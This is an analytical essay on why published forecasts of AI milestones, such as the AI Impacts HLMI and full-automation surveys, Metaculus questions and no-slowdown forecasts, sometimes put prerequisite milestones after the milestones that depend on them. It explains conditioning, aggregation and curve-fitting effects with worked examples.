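AI solved one of the problems less than three years later. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026). AI agents found the computer-checked proof, which shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that this can happen without an outside force, as Terence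 Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (November 2026).

HLMI still hasn't arrived. Even the SAR that Lifland and colleagues expect in 2027 wouldn't qualify as HLMI, which also includes physical work. If solving one of the problems is enough for the Millennium Prize task, that task came before HLMI even though its median date was later. It would also have come more than 20 years before that date, despite looking harder than all the other tasks. One early arrival doesn't prove that the median was wrong, since a forecast can give an event a small chance of happening early.

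Greenblatt's experience with software suggests one reason. His AIs completed what looked like three to twelve months of useful work on very large programming projects because they could write tests, run them and fix whatever failed, though they often made mistakes that a human would easily spot. He had expected AIs to handle tasks about four times longer when the results were easy and cheap to check and the work needed few new ideas, but the factor now seemed to be around 20. Mathematics requires more new ideas than most of this software did, but a computer can check a formal proof, so an AI can keep trying until one works. The survey's respondents may have focused more on how hard the problems were for people than on how easily a machine could check an answer.

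The respondents' answers can be defended, because in 2023 nobody could be certain that humans were able to solve the remaining Millennium Prize problems. HLMI only compares machines with human workers, so if no human could ever solve these problems, machines might outperform people at everything people can do and still not solve them. HLMI could then come first, so a forecaster could coherently give it the earlier median.

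Grigori Perelman had proved the Poincaré conjecture by 2003, so people could solve at least one of the seven problems, but this didn't guarantee that they could solve any of the other six. The AI proofs don't show whether people would eventually have solved the same problems without AI.

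## How do the conditions attached to a forecast change the order of the medians?

Even if milestone A must come before milestone B, a coherent forecaster can give A the later median when each median is conditional on its own milestone arriving. Some of the best-known AI dates are conditional in a similar way. Others are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down.

### Assuming that the milestone arrives

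Suppose a forecaster considers 100 equally likely futures, and B never arrives without A arriving first.

| Number of futures | A arrives | B arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2028 | 2030 |
| 50 | 2045 | Not this century |
| 10 | Not this century | Not this century |

A survey asks for the median date of each milestone, assuming it arrives this century. For A, the forecaster leaves out the 10 futures without it. A arrives by 2028 in 40 of the other 90, or 44%, so its median is 2045. For B, the forecaster leaves out 60 futures. B arrives in 2030 in all of the other 40, so its median is 2030, which is 15 years before the median for A, its prerequisite.

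This happens because B arrives only in the futures where A came early, so assuming that B arrives rules out a late A, while assuming that A arrives does not. Both questions include the condition "assuming that it arrives this century", but "it" refers to a different milestone in each, so the two medians are calculated over different sets of futures.

The medians return to the expected order if both are calculated over the same futures. Among the 40 futures in which B happens, the median is 2028 for A and 2030 for B. Across all 100 futures, A's median is 2045 and B has no median this century, because the probability that B has happened never exceeds 40%.

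The size of the distortion depends on how likely each milestone is to arrive at all. If A and B have probabilities a and b of arriving this century, dividing their cumulative probabilities by a and b gives the conditional curves, F_A(t)/a and F_B(t)/b. Under a strict order, F_B(t) can't exceed F_A(t), so B's conditional curve can be at most a/b times as high as A's. In the example, a/b is 90/40, or 2.25, and in 2030 B's curve (100%) is exactly 2.25 times as high as A's (44%). If a and b are equal, the medians can't invert. Without a and b, a reader can't tell from the conditional medians whether an inversion is a mistake.

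The cut-off also affects the median. If the survey's condition were that A arrives by 2040, only the 40 early futures would count and A's median would be 2028. Moving the cut-off from 2100 to 2040 makes the median 17 years earlier, even though the forecaster's beliefs haven't changed. A conditional median can't be later than its cut-off, so a survey with a 2100 cut-off couldn't produce a date like the 2116 that AI Impacts found for full automation of labor.

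### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 date for AGI assumes that AGI will arrive. It comes from a panel, launched by the institute in June 2025, of 339 experts and a group of superforecasters (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Most of the superforecasters had ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The evidence that their skill lasts comes from geopolitical questions, which usually resolve much sooner than a question about AGI.

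The AGI question was part of the eighth wave, between April 20 and May 11, 2026. Its full definition of AGI sets the bar at how well 90th-percentile professionals performed in 2025, and the AI must beat them on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job. Running it can cost up to five times as much as the human labor. (A footnote in the institute's summary describes a different test, in which AI beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.)

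Like the median expert, the median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The remaining 20% covers futures where AGI arrives after 2100, never arrives, or arrives but isn't accepted as AGI by most of the panel. The superforecasters' conditional median was 2047, three years before the experts'.

For someone with these views, the overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. The 62.5% figure is halfway between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065, which suggests an unconditional median of around 2057, about seven years later than the conditional one. This estimate is rough because it treats the medians of several answers as if one person had given them all.

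The panel also dated a nearer milestone, when an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. The institute reports these dates without assuming that the milestone arrives. Subtracting the experts' 2030 from their conditional 2050 median for AGI gives a wait of 20 years, but the gap between the unconditional medians is closer to 27. The unequal conditions only make the gap look too short here, but they could have reversed the dates if the experts had thought AGI unlikely this century but likely to come soon if it came at all.

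The AGI question asks for a forecast of whether the panel will agree that AGI exists, and people may recognise AGI late or announce it too early. Even a milestone that AGI needs by definition might therefore come after the panel has agreed that AGI exists. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises an earlier question from the same panel, which asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" AI progress in 2030. The published report described the answers as the probability of rapid progress. One forecaster might be sure that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid", while another sees a 30% chance that everyone will. Both would answer 30%, though only the second is giving a probability. The AGI question avoids this mistake by asking for the probability of a majority.

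### Assuming no deliberate slowdown

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* said that the AI Futures Project hadn't been clear about whether its dates allowed for government intervention and other slowdowns. Its supplementary materials implied that the dates did, but the forecasters hadn't thought much about it and some had explicitly assumed the opposite. They decided that future forecasts would assume progress "as fast as is technically feasible". In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) will probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown".

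Assuming no slowdown causes fewer problems than assuming arrival, because it selects the same futures for every milestone. Medians that all assume no slowdown stay in order, but one of them can fall out of order with an unconditional median. Here is another invented forecast in which A always comes first.

| Probability | Slowdown? | A arrives | B arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | No | 2027 | 2028 |
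| 20% | No | 2031 | 2032 |
| 40% | Yes | 2034 | 2036 |

Without a slowdown, the medians are 2027 for A and 2028 for B, because the first row makes up two-thirds of the no-slowdown futures. Across all the futures, they are 2031 and 2032. Both pairs are in order. But if one publisher gives A's unconditional median and another gives B's no-slowdown median, the published dates are 2031 for A and 2028 for B, which are out of order.

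### Restoring an unconditional forecast

To remove a condition C, multiply the conditional probability by the chance that C holds, then add the cases where it doesn't:

F(t) = P(C) × F(t given C) + P(not C) × F(t given not C).

In the table, B has a 67% chance of arriving by 2028 if there is no slowdown and a 0% chance if there is one. Its overall probability by 2028 is therefore 0.6 × 67% + 0.4 × 0% = 40%. By 2032 it is 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 0% = 60%, so the unconditional median is 2032.

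When the condition is arrival before 2100, the second term is zero for every date before 2100, so multiplying is enough. But a slowdown may only delay the milestone, so leaving out the second term would treat every slowdown as permanent. In the table, B's probability would then stay at 60% forever instead of reaching 100% in 2036.

Small differences between forecasts can disappear in this conversion. Lifland and colleagues put the probability of SAR in 2027 above 50%, while Mowshowitz puts it somewhat below. Someone might give it a 55% chance without a slowdown, and see a 15% chance of a slowdown that would rule it out for that year. Their overall probability would be 0.85 × 55%, or about 47%, so they could agree with both forecasts if the first assumed no slowdown and the second didn't. But Mowshowitz presents the difference as a disagreement, and separately notes that collective action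 would lengthen the timelines, so the conditions probably don't explain this difference.

A recent attempt at a full conversion used a separate panel to forecast the slowdown. Macroscopic Ventures commissioned forecasters from the Swift Centre to estimate how likely deliberate pacing was to delay top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) by at least 1, 6, 12 or 24 months. The panel gave a 19% chance to a delay of a year or more. In December 2026, Oscar's *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* combined the panel's answers with the AI Futures Project's dates. For each of the project's forecasters, Oscar shifted the August distribution for TED-AI to fit the November forecast, then added a random delay, averaging about eight months, drawn from the Swift panel's answers. The medians became seven to nine months later.

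That is enough to reverse the order of two real dates. Suppose a forecaster gives TED-AI even odds of arriving before 2028, which is in the middle of the range that Lifland and colleagues gave. Oscar's adjustment would move this median from the end of 2027 to the third quarter of 2028. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, suggests a median for superintelligence of early 2028 "without any slowdown interventions". Listing the adjusted TED-AI date next to Jurkovic's would imply that AI surpasses the best experts before it matches them. Delaying both dates by the same amount puts TED-AI first again.

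Conditions don't explain every inversion. Jurkovic's date for superintelligence is also about 22 years earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute's date for AGI, a less demanding milestone. Making both dates unconditional would widen the gap, because it would add several years to the institute's date and perhaps less than one to Jurkovic's. Most of the gap must come from real disagreement and from newer evidence, since the institute's survey closed six months before METR reported on the acceleration at Anthropic.

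### Two meanings of "no slowdown"

Oscar's calculation assumes that a slowdown is equally likely whether AI progress is fast or slow, but Oscar doubts this. Slower progress would give governments more time to pass laws, while faster progress would make a slowdown seem more urgent, and Oscar expects the first effect to be larger. Some of the Swift panel's answers fit that view. Four of its forecasters gave a 25–30% chance that government-mandated pacing would cause at least a month's delay, and four gave 55–70%. The lower group tended to expect TED-AI sooner. If Oscar is right, the conversion should have moved the early part of the curve less and the late part more.

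The same link means that "as fast as is technically feasible" and "given that no slowdown happens" can have different medians. Suppose that in 45 of 100 futures the technology would allow a milestone in 2028, and in the other 55 it would allow it in 2033. The median at full technical speed is 2033. Suppose also that slowdowns happen in 5 of the 2028 futures and 25 of the 2033 futures. The milestone then arrives in 2028 in 40 of the 70 futures without a slowdown, so the median given no slowdown is 2028.

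The first kind of forecast removes the slowdowns from every future, while the second excludes the futures that have them. The formula for restoring an unconditional forecast applies only to the second kind. Oscar's method of adding a delay to every future suits the first. The AI Futures Project's August wording describes the first kind, but its November wording could mean either.

### Are conditional questions worth the trouble?

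*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* argues that a forecast at full technical speed is more informative than one that allows for various levels of slowdown. There is a good case for this. Two people could agree about the technology and still publish different unconditional dates because they disagree about American politics. A condition keeps that disagreement out of the date, as AI Impacts also tried to do by telling respondents to assume no major negative disruption to science when dating HLMI. It also lets different people forecast the parts they know best, as the Swift panel did for pacing. And a government deciding whether to slow AI down needs to know what would happen if it didn't, which an unconditional forecast can't isolate because it already includes a guess about the government's decision.

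Conditional questions can also show where people disagree. METR (2025) ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute in which eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters predicted what would follow from hypothetical advances. One question was whether progress would more than triple in speed if AI matched top human researchers by 2027. Someone who thinks such an AI is decades away can still answer, so the answers can help separate disagreement about its effects from disagreement about when it will arrive.

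Readers have to convert the dates before they can compare them with other people's or plan around them. In Oscar's example, someone's probability of no TED-AI by the end of 2028 rises from about 20% without pacing to about 40% with it. Work that would be useful only if there is no TED-AI by then becomes twice as valuable.

No-slowdown forecasts are also hard to score. If governments impose a long pause in 2027, nobody will find out when SAR would have arrived without it. If the slowdown is smaller, people may disagree about whether the condition failed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in their own AI research, and Anthropic has committed to a 14-day wait. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the effect of such waits using the AI Futures Project's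 latest model of the period after AI research is automated. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126, because research continues in the meantime with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Few people would call 37 days a substantial slowdown, but they could easily disagree about four months. Forecasters can prevent that disagreement by stating in advance how long a delay must be to count as substantial.

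## Why did AI researchers date the automation of all tasks before the automation of all jobs?

The largest documented inversion in AI forecasts comes from the AI Impacts surveys. In the latest of the three, AI researchers' median date for automating every task was about 70 years earlier than for automating every job, even though a job looks like a kind of task. The two questions differed in several ways, but the explanation that best fits the answers is that people who think about "every task" don't think about the hardest ones.

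### The gap in three surveys

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) covers every task, and full automation of labor (FAOL) covers every occupation. If doing a job, such as a surgeon's, counts as a task, machines can't reach HLMI until they can do every job. FAOL's median date should then be no later than HLMI's, but Grace and colleagues report a later median for FAOL in all three surveys.

| Survey | 10% chance of HLMI | 10% chance of FAOL | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap at 50% |
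|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The text of their paper gives 2136 for the 2016 FAOL median, while an appendix table gives 2138. The 10% dates are also out of order, by 10 to 21 years.

In 2023, AI Impacts asked one random subset of its 2,778 respondents about HLMI and another about FAOL. It received 1,714 usable answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The dates in the table come from fitting a gamma curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves.

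Curve-fitting didn't create the gap between the two dates. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines the 2023 answers directly.

| Answers before any curve-fitting | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance within 10 years | 18% | 6% |
| Average chance within 20 years | 35% | 12% |
| Average chance within 40 years | 55% | Not asked |
| Average chance within 50 years | Not asked | 25% |
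| Median number of years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Median number of years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Median number of years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |

In the first four rows, respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and in the last three, they gave years for fixed probabilities. The 40 years in the HLMI question began as a mistake in an earlier survey, and AI Impacts kept it so that the surveys would match. FAOL looks further away than HLMI in every row that allows a comparison.

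The exact size of the gap is less certain. Half of the FAOL respondents gave no probabilities beyond 50 years, when their average was still only 25%, so the date when their curves reach 50% depends heavily on the shape of the gamma curve fitted to their answers. Adamczewski also found that, for 2080 and 2100, many respondents had FAOL curves close to 0% and many others had curves close to 100%. When an average near 50% comes from two such groups, a small change in their sizes can move the median by decades. That may be why the FAOL median moved 48 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, while the HLMI median moved only 13 years earlier.

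Measuring the gap in probability is safer. Respondents gave HLMI an average chance of 55% by 2063, but gave FAOL only 25% even by 2073. A person who held both views would have to see at least a 30% chance of HLMI coming before FAOL, which is far too high for someone who thinks HLMI requires FAOL.

### What random assignment rules out

Newer evidence can't explain this inversion, since everyone answered the 2023 survey within the same three weeks.

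Different people answered the two questions, so the gap doesn't show that any individual held inconsistent views. Someone who dated HLMI to 2040 might have dated FAOL to 2035 if AI Impacts had asked them for both dates.

But combining different people's dates can't by itself explain the gap. Because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, each group's average estimates what all the respondents would have said. Suppose every respondent had settled beliefs, understood both questions in the same way and thought HLMI required FAOL. Each would then have given FAOL at least as high a chance as HLMI by any date, and the averages would be in the same order, apart from sampling noise. With hundreds of people in each group, noise is too small to explain averages of 12% for FAOL and 35% for HLMI. Many respondents would therefore have given answers in the wrong order if they had met the two questions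 separately. Either the questions meant different things to them, or their answers depended on how AI Impacts asked.

### An assumption in only one question

AI Impacts asked respondents to date HLMI assuming that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The FAOL question did not include this assumption, so respondents who expected a major war, for example, had a reason to give FAOL a later date.

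The assumption could explain the whole gap, though, only if the researchers thought disruption very likely. The average chance of automation within 20 years was 35% with the assumption and 12% without it. If the questions differed only in this assumption, disruption would have to prevent or delay automation in about two-thirds of the futures in which it would otherwise have arrived by then. The 10-year figures, 18% and 6%, give the same fraction.

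Respondents' other answers don't fit such a gloomy view. The questions about individual jobs were in the same part of the survey as FAOL and also lacked the assumption, yet respondents gave machines an even chance of being able to replace truck drivers by about 2035. The missing assumption may have made the FAOL date somewhat later, but probably not by decades.

### Adoption and physical work

Testing the questions led Grace and colleagues to think people might have misread them in two other ways. Some might have taken FAOL to mean that employers had actually replaced their workers. Others might have thought of physical work as part of a job but not of a task.

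To prevent the first misreading, AI Impacts (2022) told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" before they dated any jobs, and reminded them about feasibility when asking which job would be among the last. The dates for individual jobs suggest that most respondents followed this instruction. Replacing truck drivers in practice would require new laws and new vehicles, and respondents who took that into account would be unlikely to have chosen a date as early as 2035. Some may still have thought about adoption when they reached FAOL, since "full automation of labor" sounds like an economy in which nobody works. But that would explain the later date for FAOL only if they also expected people to keep their jobs for decades after machines could do them better and more cheaply.

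Physical work doesn't explain much either. AI Impacts asked the FAOL group to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. Grace and colleagues sorted the 2023 answers into standard categories, and these were the most common:

| Category of occupation | Answers |
|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 91 |
| Life, physical and social science | 77 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 56 |
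| Management | 49 |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 39 |

Surgeons and some other healthcare workers need skilled hands, but most of these jobs depend mainly on thinking. Respondents who were waiting for better robots would have named more plumbers and electricians.

### AI researchers' dates for their own job

The FAOL group also dated the automation of four jobs. Truck driver and retail salesperson came before HLMI, surgeon came after it, and AI researcher came last of the four. In Grace and colleagues' chart, AI researcher falls between solving a famous open problem in mathematics, which had a median of 2050, and FAOL in 2116.

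This is a separate inversion, and a more surprising one. FAOL depends on the last job to be automated, so a few unusual occupations could delay it for a long time, but AI research is a single job that the respondents knew well. It also involves little physical work, so a reading of "task" that leaves out physical work can't explain the result.

AI Impacts' *2023 AI survey of 2778 six things* notes that the date had moved about 25 years earlier since the 2022 survey. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues expected AI to be able to take over AI research in 2027, long before machines could do every task, which reverses the order in the survey.

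### What counts as a task?

Respondents may have thought of a task as something short and clearly specified. The survey encouraged this, because each respondent also dated four tasks from a list of 39, such as folding laundry or writing a history essay for school. A job includes work that is harder to specify, such as deciding what is worth doing and taking responsibility when something goes wrong.

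The dates for AI research fit this reading. Respondents thought machines would be able to replicate a published machine-learning study in 12 years, and to carry out a new study and write a publishable paper in 19. They put the automation of the whole job of AI researcher more than 27 years away. They seem to have thought the job involved more than producing papers.

If "every task" means every well-specified task, automating all tasks (HLMI) no longer requires automating all jobs (FAOL). Machines that can do every job can presumably do the well-specified parts of those jobs too, so HLMI should come no later than FAOL, as it does in the survey's medians.

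Another answer from the same survey suggests that this isn't the full explanation. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a summary of the results, reports that respondents were asked to assume HLMI existed and estimate the chance that machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions" would follow. The median answer was 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. Machines that are vastly better at all professions have already passed the threshold for FAOL, so the typical respondent thought FAOL would probably arrive within thirty years of HLMI, if not before it. The difference between two medians isn't the same as the expected wait, but these answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that automating all jobs would take several decades longer than automating all tasks.

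### Thinking of the hardest case

The order of the questions is a better explanation. Before reaching FAOL, respondents dated the four jobs, then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated and dated that too. Someone who has just said that mathematicians' work won't be automatable for 80 years can't easily say that every job will be automatable in 40. People who dated HLMI didn't first have to name the hardest task, so they may have pictured ordinary tasks and dated those.

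Three results support this. First, the FAOL date moved with the date for the last job. Grace and colleagues compared the 2022 and 2023 answers of people who gave years for fixed probabilities, leaving out the most extreme answers. The average date moved about 32 years earlier for the last job and about 38 years earlier for FAOL, but only about 12 years earlier for HLMI.

Respondents also gave later dates to specific hard cases (surgeons, AI researchers and the unsolved mathematics problem) than to HLMI, although HLMI covers "every task", including these. If they had considered cases like these when they dated HLMI, its date should have been at least as late.

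For the third result, AI Impacts asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their area of AI had covered since they began working in it. At a constant pace, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. The HLMI median was 24 years away and the FAOL median was 93. Machines should be able to do every task much later than they match people in a typical area, but the HLMI date was only five years later. One would expect such a small gap if respondents answered the question about every task by thinking of typical ones.

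None of this is conclusive, because AI Impacts gave all the job questions to everyone who dated FAOL. A better test would ask a random half of the HLMI group to name and date the hardest task first. If their HLMI dates moved close to the FAOL dates, thinking about the hardest case would explain most of the gap. If the dates hardly moved, the difference between tasks and jobs would be a more likely cause. Asking some people both questions on the same page would also show how many accept that HLMI requires FAOL.

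Even if this explanation is right, FAOL isn't necessarily the more accurate forecast. Thinking about a hard case makes people give later dates, which can be much too late. For example, AI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in 2026, 24 years before the survey's median date.

### Answers that depend on the format

Respondents' answers also changed with the format of the question. Asking for probabilities instead of years doubled the time to a 50% chance of HLMI, from 17 years to 34, and the same thing happened with easier milestones. Adamczewski reports that the median respondent who gave probabilities saw an even chance of automating retail sales by 2043, while about 85% of those who gave years chose an earlier date. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give both equal weight.

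The question format can't explain the gap between HLMI and FAOL, because AI Impacts split both groups evenly between the two formats and the gap appears in each. But people with no settled date could easily change their answers when a question mentioned jobs or made them think of a hard case. Unsettled beliefs alone wouldn't explain why FAOL came later in all three surveys, since random errors would sometimes put it earlier.

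Some participants did contradict themselves, though not about the order of HLMI and FAOL. Grace and colleagues removed 555 answers that gave lower probabilities for later dates. These came from 206 participants (196 according to another passage of the paper), about 7% of those who answered questions about milestones. They also removed answers from 67 participants who had made this mistake at least once and whose three probabilities on another question added up to 100%. These people had probably treated each probability as the chance of arrival in a separate period. The removed answers can't have caused the gap, because the published curves leave them out.

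### One date for both questions

Adamczewski treated HLMI and FAOL as two ways of asking the same question and combined the answers. More people had answered about HLMI, so Adamczewski resampled the FAOL answers to give the two questions equal weight. The combined forecast reaches a probability of 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103.

Grace and colleagues fitted gamma curves, which can match two of a person's three points exactly but usually not the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski used more flexible curves that pass through all three, though this made little difference to the overall forecast. Adamczewski also took the median of the curves at each date instead of the average. This made more difference, but Adamczewski has very low confidence that it is an improvement.

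A practical reason for a combined date is that papers citing the 2023 survey may give only one of the two dates. Adamczewski looked at 20 such papers and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. Readers of those six would learn that AI researchers expected machines to outperform people at everything by about 2047, but not that a random group of the same researchers had given a much later date for what seems to be the same event.

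Whether 2073 is a better summary depends on why the two dates differ. If people meant the same event and the wording pushed their answers in different directions, combining the answers is a reasonable way to reduce the effect of the wording. If they took "tasks" to mean something narrower than jobs, 2073 falls between the dates of two different events and is not a forecast of either. The evidence for the hardest-case explanation favors combining the answers, but it is too weak to justify publishing 2073 without the two original dates.

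Adamczewski would rather not publish a single year. Even the combined forecast doesn't show how widely respondents disagreed. The middle half of them gave automation by 2048 a chance of between 1% and 60%. For a very short summary, Adamczewski suggests giving the 20% and 80% dates, 2048 and 2103.

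## When does combining people or models put the dates out of order?

Most published dates for AI milestones combine several people's forecasts or several models' results. If everyone dates both milestones, A and B, and each person's own dates are in order, the usual ways of combining forecasts keep the order. The combined dates can fall out of order when the dates for A and B come from different sets of answers or are combined by different rules.

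### Why combining usually keeps the order

Suppose three people all think that A must come before B, and each gives a median date for both.

| Person | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2028 | 2045 |
| Second | 2035 | 2036 |
| Third | 2040 | 2041 |

The median A date is 2035, from the second person, and the median B date is 2041, from the third. Although the medians come from different people, they must be in order because each person's A date is no later than their B date. If we replace each B date in the list with the same person's A date, one person at a time, each replacement moves a date earlier or leaves it unchanged, so the median never gets later. The final list contains only A dates, so the median A date can't be later than the median B date.

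The same argument works for any rule that treats both milestones alike and never gives a later date because someone's forecast moved earlier. Averaging the cumulative probabilities is one such rule. Each person's chance of A by date t is at least as high as their chance of B, so the same is true of the averages. The average can be weighted, provided each person has the same weight for both milestones. Taking the median of everyone's probabilities at each date, as Adamczewski did with the AI Impacts answers, also keeps the order.

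Using one rule to combine forecasts for A and another for B can put the dates out of order, because two reasonable rules can turn the same answers into very different dates. Suppose two people each give A a 60% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 40% chance of arriving in 2060, while a third is sure it will arrive in 2060. Their medians are 2030, 2030 and 2060, so the median of their medians is 2030. But their average probability for 2030 is only 40%, so the median of their averaged curve is 2060. If all three expect B two years after A, the two rules give 2032 and 2062 for B. Taking A's date from the averaged curve and B's from the median of medians then puts A in 2060 and B in 2032. Both rules are in common use. Müller and Bostrom published medians of medians, and Grace and colleagues published medians of averaged curves.

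### When different people answer

The swapping argument works only if every person gives dates for both A and B. If some people give a date for only one, the result depends on how many of them there are and how unusual their views are.

For example, if 100 people date both milestones and 20 more date only B, B's median is about the 60th earliest of 120 dates. Even if all 20 extra people gave early dates, at least 40 of the original 100 put B at or before its median. Those 40 put A at least as early, so B's median can't be earlier than the 40th earliest date for A. When the two groups overlap heavily, B's median can therefore rank only a little earlier than the middle A date, but there is no limit if nobody dates both milestones.

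Random assignment prevents most of this trouble, as it did in the AI Impacts surveys, but people on a public forecasting platform choose their own questions.

### Metaculus's two questions

The forecasting platform Metaculus has two long-running questions about general AI. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) covers the easier milestone. According to *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, a single system must pass a fairly weak Turing test, score 90% on a test of common-sense language understanding, and match a 75th-percentile student on the math section of the SAT, the American college admissions exam. It must also learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play.

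Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, asks about a harder milestone. The question's Turing test, as quoted in Manifold's copy of the same title, lasts two hours. Participants can exchange images and audio as well as text, and the judges try to expose the machine.

The definitions don't guarantee that weak general AI comes before general AI, although it looks like a prerequisite. The weak definition allows only a handful of SAT papers in the system's training data and limits its hours of game play, and the general definition repeats neither limit. A system trained on thousands of SAT papers might meet the general definition but fail the weak one. A coherent forecaster could therefore give general AI the earlier median, though this would be a strange reason to make it much earlier.

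The dates have been well apart in each of these four snapshots:

| Snapshot | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 2026 | April 2030 |
| Mid-October 2025 | August 2027 | October 2033 |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| About the third quarter of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

In the 2026 snapshot, the middle half of the Metaculus forecast ran from September 2026 to November 2029 for weakly general AI and from March 2028 to October 2036 for general AI, so the quartiles are in order too. Weakly general AI had a 50% chance of arriving by September 2027, and general AI had less than a 25% chance. If the forecast for weakly general AI did not change, the probability of general AI by that date would have to rise by more than 25 percentage points before the medians fell out of order.

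The two crowds are not the same, however. In February 2025, Metaculus had 1,591 forecasters on the weak question and 1,499 on the general one, so at least 92 people had answered only the weak question. By 2026 the general question had the larger crowd, about 1,900 compared with 1,800, so some people must have answered only that one. Even people who answer both may update one and forget the other. In the second half of October 2025, the median date for the weak question moved two months later, while the median date for the general question moved four months earlier. One piece of news could lead a coherent forecaster to make both changes, but it seems more likely that different people were updating.

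### Dropping the people who answer "never"

Some surveys let people answer "never", and analysts may leave those people out because they gave no year to use in the calculation. Suppose five people give dates for milestones A and B, and each thinks A must come first.

| Person | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2030 | 2033 |
| 2 | 2032 | 2035 |
| 3 | 2040 | Never |
| 4 | 2060 | Never |
| 5 | 2070 | Never |

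The median for A is 2040. The median of the two numerical answers for B is 2034, six years earlier, although nobody contradicted themselves. The people who gave a year for B are the ones who expected A soonest, so dropping the others removes the late dates from B's list but not from A's. Asking people to assume that the milestone arrives has a similar effect, but it removes the futures in which the milestone arrives late from each person's forecast, rather than removing people from the survey.

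Counting "never" as later than any year fixes this. Three of the five people answered "never" for B, so B's median is "never" rather than a year, and nothing is out of order. The fix works because it ensures that moving a forecast earlier can't make the median later. Dropping the "never" answers removes that guarantee. If person 3 changed "never" to 2060, the numerical answers for B would be 2033, 2035 and 2060, and their median would move from 2034 to 2035, even though person 3 now expects B sooner.

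Dropping a few answers changes the median only slightly. If 10 of 100 people answer "never", the median of the other 90 lies between the 45th and 46th earliest answers, when it should lie between the 50th and 51st. The effect would be smaller on Metaculus, where the two questions cover dates up to about 2200. In February 2025, only 1.5% of the weak forecast and 1.7% of the general one lay beyond that range.

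### Curves that cross where nobody was asked

Surveys usually ask each person for two or three points on their curve, then fit a smooth curve to the answers. The fitted curves can be out of order even when the points are in order.

The log-logistic curve, which statisticians often use for waiting times, is a simple example. Under this curve, the odds of an event (the chance that it has happened divided by the chance that it hasn't) grow by a fixed factor each time the number of years quadruples. Suppose a forecaster gives A a 20% chance within 10 years and a 33% chance within 40, and gives B 4% and 25%. A's odds double, from 1/4 to 1/2, while B's rise eightfold, from 1/24 to 1/3. In the fitted curves, the odds keep growing by these same factors with each further quadrupling.

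| Years from now | 10 (asked) | 40 (asked) | 160 (fitted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| B | 4% | 25% | 73% |

B is less likely than A at both dates in the question, but the curves cross after 60 years, and the fitted medians are 160 years for A and about 83 for B. These medians come entirely from the choice of curve, since the forecaster said nothing about those dates.

This is a real risk for distant milestones such as full automation of labor. In the AI Impacts survey, the median date for that milestone was decades later than the last date that half of the respondents were asked about.

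Fitting a curve can also break the rule that an earlier forecast never gives a later median. If the forecaster in the example raises A's 10-year probability from 10% to 20% and leaves the 40-year probability at 33%, the fitted median moves from about 76 years to 160. The higher early probability means a slower rise between the two points, and the fitted curve continues that slower rise after year 40.

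The AI Futures Project noticed similar behavior in METR's measurements of the length of coding task that AIs can complete. METR fits an S-shaped curve to each AI's success rates, and an AI that does strictly better on one group of tasks sometimes gets a shorter reported length. Kokotajlo guessed that this and some other flaws in the method make little difference in practice.

If both questions use the same dates, joining each set of answers with straight lines keeps B's line at or below A's between those dates. Smooth curves don't guarantee this, especially when they don't pass through all the answers. Suppose the AI Impacts respondent whose 90% became 99.98% on the fitted curve had been answering about B, and had given A a 95% chance by the same date. If A's curve fitted well, B would appear about five percentage points more likely than its prerequisite, even at a date the survey asked about.

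### Different weights for different milestones

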